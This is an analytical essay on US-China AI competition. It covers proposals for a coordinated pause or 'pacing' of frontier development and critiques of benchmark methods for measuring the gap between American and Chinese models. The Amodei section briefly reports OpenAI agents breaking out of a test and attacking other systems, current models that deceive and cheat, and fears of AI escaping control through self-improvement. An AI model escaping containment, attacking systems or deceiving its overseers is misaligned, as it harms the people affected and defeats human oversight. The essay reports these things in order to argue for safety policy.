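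Chinese developers' intentions may matter less than what their models can do. Triolo stresses that China's leading AI developers are civilian companies with few or no military ties, but an army can download open weights, and the government can demand help from companies under its authority. A model that Alibaba or Moonshot built to sell coding help could find weaknesses in an American power grid. This gives Washington a strong reason to care how good Chinese models are, but a weaker reason to hurry towards superintelligence, since the United States could also respond by repairing its software.

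The historian Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. Ó hÉigeartaigh would agree about the companies. Their disagreement about the superpowers is partly over whether two countries can be in a race when only one of them is trying to build superintelligence.

### What evidence of a Chinese race would look like

A Communist Party directive making superintelligence a national goal, with a budget and a deadline, would come close to refuting this view on its own. So would an order to pool the chips of Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies for a single training project. Outsiders might also see other evidence against it, such as the government classifying frontier research, forbidding labs to publish weights, or paying them to neglect their products and build larger models.

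Smaller signs are harder to interpret. Chinese authorities have reportedly warned leading AI figures not to travel to the United States, in case Americans detained them or pressed them for secrets. A government might do that to protect valuable companies, even if it weren't pursuing superintelligence. DeepSeek's new policy of withholding some of its most capable models is also ambiguous, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a lab is keeping a model closed for safety or reserving it for the state.

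The timing of a Chinese decision to race would also matter. If China openly began racing in 2027, people who want an American lead would say it had been racing all along, while Ó hÉigeartaigh could say America had talked it into racing. Internal documents showing that Beijing was already trying to build superintelligence first before Washington restricted its access to chips in 2022 would mean the race had never been a fiction. A decision made in 2026 or 2027 that cited American controls and promises of dominance would suggest his warning had been correct.

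## The view that both countries should slow down together

People who want both countries to slow down argue that Americans and Chinese share a danger. If an AI system escaped its developers' control and spread through the world's computers, it would threaten Shanghai as much as San Francisco, whoever had built it. Being ahead wouldn't protect the leading country, and hurrying to stay ahead might cause the accident sooner.

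A lab that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, and one of them may build the same dangerous system a few months later. Countries face the same problem on a larger scale. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, described the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by pressing on even though everyone would be better off if they all held back. Supporters of a joint slowdown conclude that any limit has to bind all the serious competitors at once, and that each must be able to check on the others.

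Supporters of a joint slowdown disagree about how far it should go. Some would ban superintelligence altogether, while others want labs to keep training and releasing new models, but at a slower pace. Until 2026, most advocates of either position worked outside the leading labs.

### How the idea reached the labs

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for six months. The labs did not pause. In October 2025, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it.

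Axios reported that on 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, is mostly about AI doing AI research. In May Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its products and systems, and the length of task that leading models could complete was doubling about every four months. Humans still chose which problems to work on. If models took over choosing problems too, each generation could design the next, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Small faults in a model's behaviour might then grow with each generation until people lost control.

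Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" and said it expected to take part if the other leading developers verifiably did so, but it did not offer to stop by itself. Several well-funded labs, in more than one country, would have to stop on the same terms. They would also need to agree in advance what would start the pause, what would end it and who would settle disputes.

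Anthropic acknowledged that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and that a lab that secretly continued could take the lead. It cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites, as evidence that rivals can build a verification system, though it noted that this kind of trust had taken decades to build. The treaty is a mixed precedent, since it removed a whole class of missiles but collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of cheating.

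### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

Clark complained to the BBC that AI companies had an accelerator but no brake. On 28 July employees of several AI companies asked the US government to back international work on the technical tools and rules "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), said that leading companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that society "may need the option to buy time". It asked for government help because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

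A copy made on the day of publication lists 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). By 24 September there were more than 1,300, according to *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an economics paper on when rival companies will restrain themselves. Many were senior, including Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and its chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) names four companies, all American or American-owned.

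According to Axios, Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped word the text his employees signed and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

The signatories made a modest request that, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, did not call for a stop or a pause. That probably helped to attract so many of them, but their number doesn't show how many wanted to slow down that autumn and how many wanted only a precaution they never expected to use. Leo Gao of OpenAI was in the first group and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". OpenAI itself said only that a need might arise "at some point in the future". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, defends the modest request by arguing that companies and governments can't improvise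 this kind of cooperation in an emergency.

### What changed in Amodei's position

Amodei had been one of the best-known sceptics. In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He wrote that if every company in democratic countries held back, authoritarian countries would "simply keep going", because AI was so valuable and nobody could enforce a deal.

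On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. A few days earlier, a researcher named Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, he said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, in July a group of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked other companies' systems. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

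He still thought that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. He wrote that studying the dangers of powerful AI on the models of that period was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn from them. He believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

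Amodei's opinion of the Chinese government hardly changed. In a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026), he wrote that American companies should slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. If they slowed further, he argued, Chinese projects would pull ahead and either run the risks that American labs were avoiding or gain the means to dominate democracies militarily. He continued to support chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

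Amodei's support for a slowdown is consistent with his January argument, since the United States can slow down by the length of its lead without asking China for anything. But he wants a slowdown of a year or two. If the lead is only the few weeks that Chow reported in July, American labs would first have to widen it or get Beijing to slow down as well.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States could slow down for a while and still recover its position. It has about nine times as much AI compute as China, which Parrack thinks matters more than a few months' lead in research. As AI systems do more of the work, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers, more experiments and more AI workers throughout its economy. Parrack recognises that this could fail if export controls broke down, or if China pooled its chips and American companies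 couldn't pool theirs. Under this argument, slowing down depends on the same chip restrictions that many Chinese officials regard as an attempt to hold their country back.

Anthropic's statements are also hard to reconcile from outside. In June it said it would probably join a verified temporary pause, but in November its chief executive called pausing undesirable. He may have meant only a long or unilateral pause, though a Chinese official could reasonably be unsure what was on offer.

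### Proposals for slowing down

Amodei proposed three steps in September. Each frontier company would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as bank regulators place supervisors inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible". Anthropic committed to the first step and had begun working with such evaluators by November, when Amodei added an outline for US legislation that includes a speed limit intended to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Most of these measures would bind American companies, and China would be dealt with later.

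Albert Wenger, a venture capitalist, would begin with an agreement between the United States and China to cap the electrical capacity of new data centres. He proposed this in *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, which he wrote before Xi Jinping's visit to the United States in September. Wenger argues that recursive self-improvement will need enormous amounts of new computing capacity, so even a crude limit on construction would delay it considerably. With a cap, negotiators wouldn't have to define a dangerous model or agree on how to test one.

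He bases the checks on those used for nuclear material. Each country would declare its large data centres, which are visible to satellites and give off a lot of heat. An international body could keep a record of advanced chips because only a few companies make them, and it would send inspectors to the data centres. Other countries could join and would be allowed to build enough computing capacity for their own populations.

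Wenger also thinks that nearly everyone would gain economically. Businesses are years away from making full use of existing models, he says, while labs spend ever more on the next ones because none dares to stop. With a cap, the labs' income could catch up with their spending. China would have time to build up demand at home, and the United States could sort out its electricity supply. He expects share prices to fall but prefers a controlled fall now to a crash later. A president would still find that hard to accept, because roughly 40% of the US stock market, by Axios's estimate, is in companies whose value depends on AI.

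The cap's great strength is that it limits something large and visible. It would work less well over time, because developers could replace old chips with more efficient ones and find training methods that need less compute. Wenger also doesn't say how much each country could build. If both added the same amount, the United States would keep most of its present advantage. If China could build until it matched the United States, Americans would give up that advantage by agreeing to slow down.

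Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing won't accept any pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be prepared to threaten "throttling" and then give up the threat in exchange for a mutual agreement. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommended a gentler start, with officials using their September talks to define urgent safety concerns and share research.

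### A response from Shanghai

The most detailed Chinese response is a Fudan University commentary, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (17 June 2026). It accepts that a pause would need both the United States and China, but doubts that one will happen, because labs can train models covertly in private data centres and outsiders cannot easily detect a better algorithm. Models also change within weeks or months, so several generations might appear during negotiations. Thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source developers would remain outside any deal between large companies. In May the Pentagon arranged to run eight companies' AI on its classified networks, which would make inspection even harder.

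The commentators are even more sceptical about Anthropic's motives. The company filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 June, days after investors had valued it at $965 billion, and published its proposal three days later. On 9 June it released two more powerful models. The commentators think a reputation for safety raises the company's value, and that evidence of fast-improving models also advertises those models to investors.

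They overstate the contradiction. Anthropic had asked for a coordinated pause and had never promised to stop releasing models in the meantime. But Chinese readers have other grounds for suspicion. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, half a dozen Anthropic engineers were reportedly helping the National Security Agency with offensive cyber operations that month. The article presumed that the targets were China and Iran. The university commentary isn't government policy, and it appeared before the July statement and Amodei's September essay, but it suggests that a proposal from Anthropic in particular would have to overcome considerable distrust in China.

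### Would limits protect the companies asking for them?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends rules in its own favour, often to keep out competitors. The Fudan commentators recount that David Sacks accused Anthropic of trying to use regulation this way against cheaper open-source models. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition is producing a race to the bottom, but he notes that Anthropic is winning that race and objects to letting the industry police itself.

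Anthropic's rivals also support pacing, which makes a plot by one company unlikely, but large companies that are already ahead could still share an interest in limits. Whether limits would protect these companies depends on the details. A cap on new data centres would favour companies that already own many. A speed limit on only the most advanced models would have the opposite effect, because smaller companies could keep improving while the leaders waited. Karpf's objection is a good reason for public authorities to write the limits, but a much weaker reason to have no limits.

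### Is it naive to expect China to comply?

The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) argues that even if inspectors could reliably catch a country cheating on a pause, other governments would have no way to compel one as powerful as China or the United States to stop. It also warns that a working pause would require surveillance and control of computing worldwide.

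The United States and the Soviet Union kept to arms agreements, though nobody could compel the Soviets to, largely because each country knew the other would resume building if it cheated. Supporters of a joint slowdown in AI rely on the same logic. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes verification as a way for both countries to slow down without naive trust. But the threat to resume works only if the honest side discovers the cheating in time. If AI were rapidly improving itself, a few months of secret work might make retaliation useless.

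Other critics think Amodei is too suspicious of China. Shultz complains that Amodei implies, without evidence, that people there don't care about losing control of AI. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues, but he finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei warns that advanced AI may escape human control, yet he assumes that China's AI will obey the Chinese state. If that warning is right, the Communist Party has as much to lose as anyone. The case for expecting China to comply with a slowdown rests on that self-interest more than on goodwill, and it will be weak as long as Chinese leaders think the danger is remote.

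### Why don't the labs just stop?

Critics of the July statement also accused the industry of asking Washington to halt work that the industry could halt itself (The AI Daily Brief, *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down*, 2026). Anthropic had already said that one lab could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change which company led.

The answer is reasonable for a complete stop, but labs can take smaller steps. Anthropic at first limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations, and OpenAI has since interrupted some of its training after safety incidents. Both companies remained among the leaders. Labs could also make agreements with each other. John Schulman, a signatory who is chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. On 4 September, in a letter published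 by the New York State Assembly (2026), state legislators responsible for three of the strongest American AI safety laws called on the labs to set up a pacing framework at once.

Amodei replies that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support, and competition law does restrict what rivals may agree among themselves. Voters might well welcome government support. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an Associated Press-NORC poll from early October in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly.

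## How the gap between US and Chinese models is measured

Amodei argues that American labs should slow down only by the length of their lead, which requires knowing how long that lead is. In spring 2026, two careful sources gave very different answers. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded from March figures that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". On 1 May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the American frontier.

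Both conclusions rest on real data. Stanford's researchers measured which models' answers people prefer, while CAISI measured which problems a model can solve, including some from unpublished tests. The two also calculated their headline figures differently, which matters nearly as much as the difference in testing.

### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI ran V4 on nine benchmarks in five domains. Two were held out, meaning developers can't train on their questions. One was a semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a model has to work out an abstract rule from a few examples. The other was CAISI's own PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a working command-line program in a different programming language. The cyber test, CTF-Archive-Diamond, consists of 285 difficult hacking challenges.

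| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (held-out) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
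| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |

V4 came within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, on six of the nine tests and was 33 to 39 points behind on the other three. Both models scored 96% on PUMaC, a student mathematics competition, but on PortBench V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Even GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap American model, scored 93% on PUMaC. Researchers call such a test saturated because nearly every strong model gets nearly everything right, so the scores no longer separate them.

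DeepSeek's own published results put V4 roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both about two months old at the time. CAISI's table partly supports this. Averaged by domain, without the cyber test and the two held-out tests, V4 scores 84% and Opus 4.6 scores 85%. With all nine tests, the averages are 63% and 71%. The table is therefore consistent with the two-month lag implied by DeepSeek's results if those three tests are excluded, and with a much longer lag if they are included.

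### From scores to odds

To get a single figure for each model, CAISI borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory (IRT). It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Its formula is:

p = σ(θ − δ)

- p is the probability that a particular model solves a particular task.
- θ (theta) is the model's capability.
- δ (delta) is the task's difficulty.
- σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

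A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its capability, θ, equals the task's difficulty, δ. Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, so a computer searches for the values that best fit the record of successes and failures. A task that most models fail gets a high δ, and a model that solves many such tasks gets a high θ. CAISI gave the five domains equal weight, so the single cyber test counted as much as the three mathematics contests together.

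The formula is easier to interpret as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds that a model solves a task are e^(θ − δ). If we divide one model's odds by another's on the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio depends only on the difference in capability. CAISI then rescaled capability so that every 200 points triples the odds.

GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on this scale and V4 scored 800. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so the 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 12.5 times V4's odds. If V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 solves it about 93% of the time.

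The same difference looks large or small depending on the task. On tasks where V4 succeeds 90% of the time, the formula predicts that GPT-5.5 will succeed about 99% of the time, an improvement few users would notice. On tasks where V4 succeeds only 5% of the time, it predicts about 40% for GPT-5.5, which could determine whether a company can automate a job.

CAISI gave each score a margin of error of 28 points either way. If the two errors are independent, GPT-5.5's advantage in odds is between 10 and 16 times. That range doesn't account for the choice of tests or for flaws in the formula, which assumes that GPT-5.5 has the same advantage on every kind of task. The PUMaC and PortBench results suggest its advantage varies between kinds of task.

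CAISI estimated the lag in months by plotting leading models' capability against their release dates, using 35 models and 16 benchmarks, and drawing a trend line for each country. The Chinese line was about eight months behind the American one. V4's capability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

### Objections to CAISI's figure

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which also licenses chip exports. It is therefore reasonable to suspect bias in its measurements, but the direction of any bias is unclear. An official could cite a long Chinese lag as proof that export controls work, or a short one as a reason to tighten them.

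CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't drop the ones on which V4 did well. It ran V4 with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, to check that it had installed the model correctly. It also gave every model the same agent software and the same limits on computation, and published its formula and weights.

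Committing to the tests beforehand rules out one kind of cherry-picking, but the tests could still have been a poor choice. Hacking and abstract puzzles get two-fifths of the weight, which is more than someone who cared mainly about science and mathematics would give them. CAISI was also more selective in presenting the results than in calculating them. One of its charts shows the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported alongside CAISI's own, but it includes only the CAISI benchmarks on which V4 fell behind.

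Some of the evidence is also thin or hard to check. CAISI ran only part of the cyber test on V4 and used its statistical model to estimate the rest, although that score carried a fifth of the total weight. When CAISI examined Kimi K3 in July, it based its cyber estimate on a single benchmark of 41 tasks and reported a wider margin of error to reflect this. Outsiders can't inspect PortBench's questions, because publishing them would let developers train on them, and CAISI had not yet published a detailed description of the test.

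CAISI's limits on computation may have lowered V4's scores. It allowed a million weighted tokens per task on PortBench and the cyber test, and half that on SWE-Bench Verified. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and a model that needs many of them can run out before it finishes. CAISI says its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably in part because of this limit. AISI, its British counterpart, says its own tests probably underestimate open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

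It is also unclear how well IRT suits AI benchmarks. Psychologists developed it for exams that thousands of people take. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmarks usually involve far fewer test-takers and far more questions, and that the models' abilities may fall into clusters instead of spreading out evenly.

These objections make eight months a rough estimate, but they don't show that the models are equal. Artificial Analysis, a private testing company, found a similar pattern in *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), published the day before CAISI's results. V4 scored 52 on a general index, Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro scored 54, and GPT-5.5 scored 60. The gap was much wider on the hardest tests. The three Chinese models solved 4 to 12% of a set of research-level physics problems, against 27%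 for GPT-5.5. They completed 43 to 46% of a set of difficult command-line tasks, against 61% for GPT-5.5.

### What an Arena rating means

Stanford's finding of near parity comes from Arena, a website where a user enters a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. In March 2026 the top-rated American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points, and the top-rated Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464.

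On a chess-style rating scale, a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. The chance that a user prefers the higher-rated model is therefore 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the difference in ratings. With a difference of 39 points, users would choose the American model over the Chinese one about 56% of the time.

Stanford HAI describes the same difference as a lead of 2.7%, which is 39 points divided by a rating of 1,464. A percentage like this makes sense only on a scale with a true zero, such as weight or income. Arena's zero is arbitrary, like zero degrees Celsius. Its predictions would stay the same if every rating were shifted by 1,000 points, but the American lead would become 1.6% if the ratings were raised and 8.4% if they were lowered. Stanford also reports one 49-point gap, between the best closed and the best open model, as 3.3% in one place and 3.4% in another, apparently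 because it divided by a different model's rating each time.

*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put the gap at "around 3 percent" in October and called it the lowest on record. Readers may take this to mean that Chinese models can do 97% of what American ones can, but that doesn't follow from a difference in ratings.

A 56% chance of winning a vote fairly reflects everyday use, where most people asking a chatbot for a recipe or a cover letter would be about as happy with either model. But votes don't detect differences in ability well, since many requests are easy for both models and users may favour a pleasant style. In May 2023 GPT-4 led Vicuna-13B, a small open model, by 174 points. That was a very large gap by Arena's standards, yet by the same formula Vicuna would still have won more than a quarter of the votes.

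Developers can also tailor models to Arena. Research cited by Stanford's team found that companies may be able to test several versions of a model privately, and that training on extra data from Arena-style votes improves results on tests derived from Arena. In 2025, critics accused Meta of using specialised versions of its Llama 4 model to climb the rankings, which Meta disputed.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

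The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale in a way that resembles CAISI's. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The extra term, α, is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise as models improve. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, for example, are equally difficult on this scale but have slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating two models of nearly equal strength, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range. CAISI's simpler formula gives every task the same slope.

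Epoch fits all three quantities at once and reports C as the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so percentages of an ECI score are meaningless, as are percentages of an Arena rating. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to receive an ECI score, so a developer can't get one from saturated tests alone.

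Epoch AI found that between January 2026 and the time of its comparison, the best open-weight models were on average 8 points and four months behind the best closed ones. Epoch compared open and closed models rather than Chinese and US ones, but the leading open models in that period were Chinese.

The two averages look inconsistent. The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate a gain of 8 points takes nearly seven months. Epoch compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

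### Turning points into months

Much of the discrepancy arises because scores jump when new models are released. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on the ECI. GPT-5 had come close to that in August 2025 with 150, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed it in November with 153.5. The lag is five months if counted from Gemini 3 Pro and more than eight months if counted from GPT-5. A straight line between the two American models' scores reaches 151.6 in late September, which gives a lag of about seven months.

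Dividing the score gap by a two-year average rate of progress overstates the lag after a run of big American releases. When an American lab releases a much better model, the score gap widens that day, but the lag doesn't change, because it is counted from the date when American models first reached the Chinese level. Chinese models can then be many points behind a frontier that was at their level only a few months earlier.

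The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which is wider than the 8-point gap. Some of the error probably shifts American and Chinese scores in the same direction, so the gap between them is likely to be less uncertain than either score.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a post by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), shows how much the choice of method alone can change the estimated gap. It distinguishes the backward-looking gap, which is the usual lag, from the forward-looking gap, which is the time Chinese models will need to reach the current American level. It then applies several methods to Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026.

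| Measure | Estimated gap |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest US models | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 months |
| ECI, nearest US models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| ECI, trend lines | 6.1 months |
| ECI, forward-looking, to match Claude Mythos Preview | 11 months |

The last figure is the least certain. Epoch had not scored Mythos Preview, so the blogger estimated its ECI from Anthropic's own version of the index, then assumed that Chinese progress would continue on its existing trend. But it is the most relevant figure for someone who wants American labs to pause, because it estimates how long they could stop before Chinese labs reached today's American level. That equals the time since American labs passed the current Chinese level only if Chinese labs cover the distance as fast as American labs did.

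### Which tests go into an index

The table above also shows a large difference between two respected indexes, the Artificial Analysis index and the ECI. Artificial Analysis takes a weighted average of test scores and chooses the weights itself. This is easy to understand, but the result depends heavily on the company's judgement about which work matters. The ECI relies less on anyone's choice of weights, though it still reflects only the benchmarks that someone has built and run. scaling01 regards the Artificial Analysis index as a guide to everyday usefulness and the ECI as a better measure of general ability.

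When Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of its index on 27 October 2026, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model widened from 3 points to 12. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. The new version has nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The company removed three older tests, replaced or updated others, and added two demanding ones. FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 programming tasks, graded on whether the software's maintainer would accept the change. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 research tasks that a model must do at the command line.

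The share of the index that relies on private questions or answers also rose to 60%. Artificial Analysis had already doubled it to 40% in September, with the stated aim of stopping labs from gaming the results. If a developer trains a model on published questions, deliberately or by accident, the model's score will overstate how well it handles new ones. The wider gap could therefore mean that Chinese labs had been training their models to do well on the old tests.

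Privacy is probably only part of the explanation. Five tests make up the private 60%, and they don't include the two on which Kimi K3.1 Pro fell furthest behind. It scored 34% to Opus 5.5's 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science, and 37% to 68% on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 expert-level questions. With Artificial Analysis's weights, these two tests account for about 7 of the 12 points. Their questions are public, but Terminal-Bench-Science was new, so developers had had little time to prepare for it. Both tests are also hard. Artificial Analysis changed the privacy, novelty and difficulty of its tests at the same time, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed.

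Agent tasks, in which a model takes many steps on a computer without help, can widen a gap because an early mistake may ruin everything that follows. But the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of general command-line work. Its known weakness is scientific work, so an index that gave less weight to science would show a smaller gap.

Version changes also make long-term comparisons unreliable. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), a December article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, contrasted a 4-point gap in January with an 18-point gap in December. Artificial Analysis had replaced most of the tests in between, and only the increase from 12 points to 18 was measured with version 5. Since October, the company has also published a separate Progress Index designed for comparisons over time.

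Developers have even more freedom in choosing which results to publish. Moonshot's figures for Kimi K3, for example, may all be accurate and still make the model look better than it is. Moonshot reported 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. According to scaling01, 24 of the 35 covered images or agent tasks, and none covered cybersecurity or long documents. Early results from Epoch on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, put Kimi K3 behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

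Independent testers struggle to keep their tests hard enough. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA-Diamond in September because it was saturated, only four months after CAISI had used it on V4. Some popular tests also contain many bad questions. A review cited in Stanford's survey found that 42% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were invalid. When a test is full of errors or nearly every model passes it, models of quite different ability get similar scores. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026) that labs are much better at raising scores than anyone is at designing meaningful tests at the frontier.

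### Cost and unreleased models

A model's score also depends on how long it is allowed to reason. At its lowest effort setting, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on version 5 of the index and costs $0.98 per task. At its highest, it scores 58 and costs $10.04 per task. That 23-point difference is nearly twice the gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Most headline comparisons use the highest setting, which is suitable for judging the limits of the technology but not value for money.

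CAISI also compared the cost of V4 with that of GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher.

All these measures depend on models that outsiders can test, but the labs also have models that outsiders can't. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before selected partners did and while the public was still using weaker models. Including such a model would widen the score gap and lengthen the forward-looking gap, but it would change the backward-looking gap only if a Chinese model had come close to it. Dating every model from its first internal use could also change the backward-looking gap if American labs hold their models back for longer than Chinese labs do. scaling01 thinks they do, because they test safety more thoroughly, and suggests that this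 might add a month. Few labs publish the dates needed to check this.

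## How the lead has moved since 2023

From the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 to December 2025, American companies built every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index of general capability. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the lag was always between four and 14 months.

The American lead has varied a good deal around its average. It shrinks sharply when a Chinese lab releases a strong model, and grows again when American labs respond with new models.

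Zhang Yaqin, founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, says China was two to three years behind the US before DeepSeek emerged and two to three months behind afterwards, according to China Daily. Both figures are outside the range Epoch measured, so he probably exaggerates how much DeepSeek narrowed the gap.

### From DeepSeek-R1 to the end of 2025

DeepSeek-R1 was near the top of Arena's user-voted rankings by February 2025, a month after its release. American and Chinese models have since swapped places at the top several times, according to Stanford findings that China Daily reported.

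R1 was much weaker at work that takes many steps. When CAISI tested it, R1 solved 25% of the programming problems in SWE-Bench Verified and 17% of the security exercises in Cybench. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out ten months after R1, in November 2025, solved 56% and 40%. CAISI rated it the most capable Chinese model at the time, but OpenAI's GPT-5, released three months earlier, solved 63% and 74%. K2 Thinking came closest in mathematics, where it narrowly beat GPT-5 on one of two school-level competitions. A month after its release, people had downloaded K2 Thinking only a tenth as often as R1.

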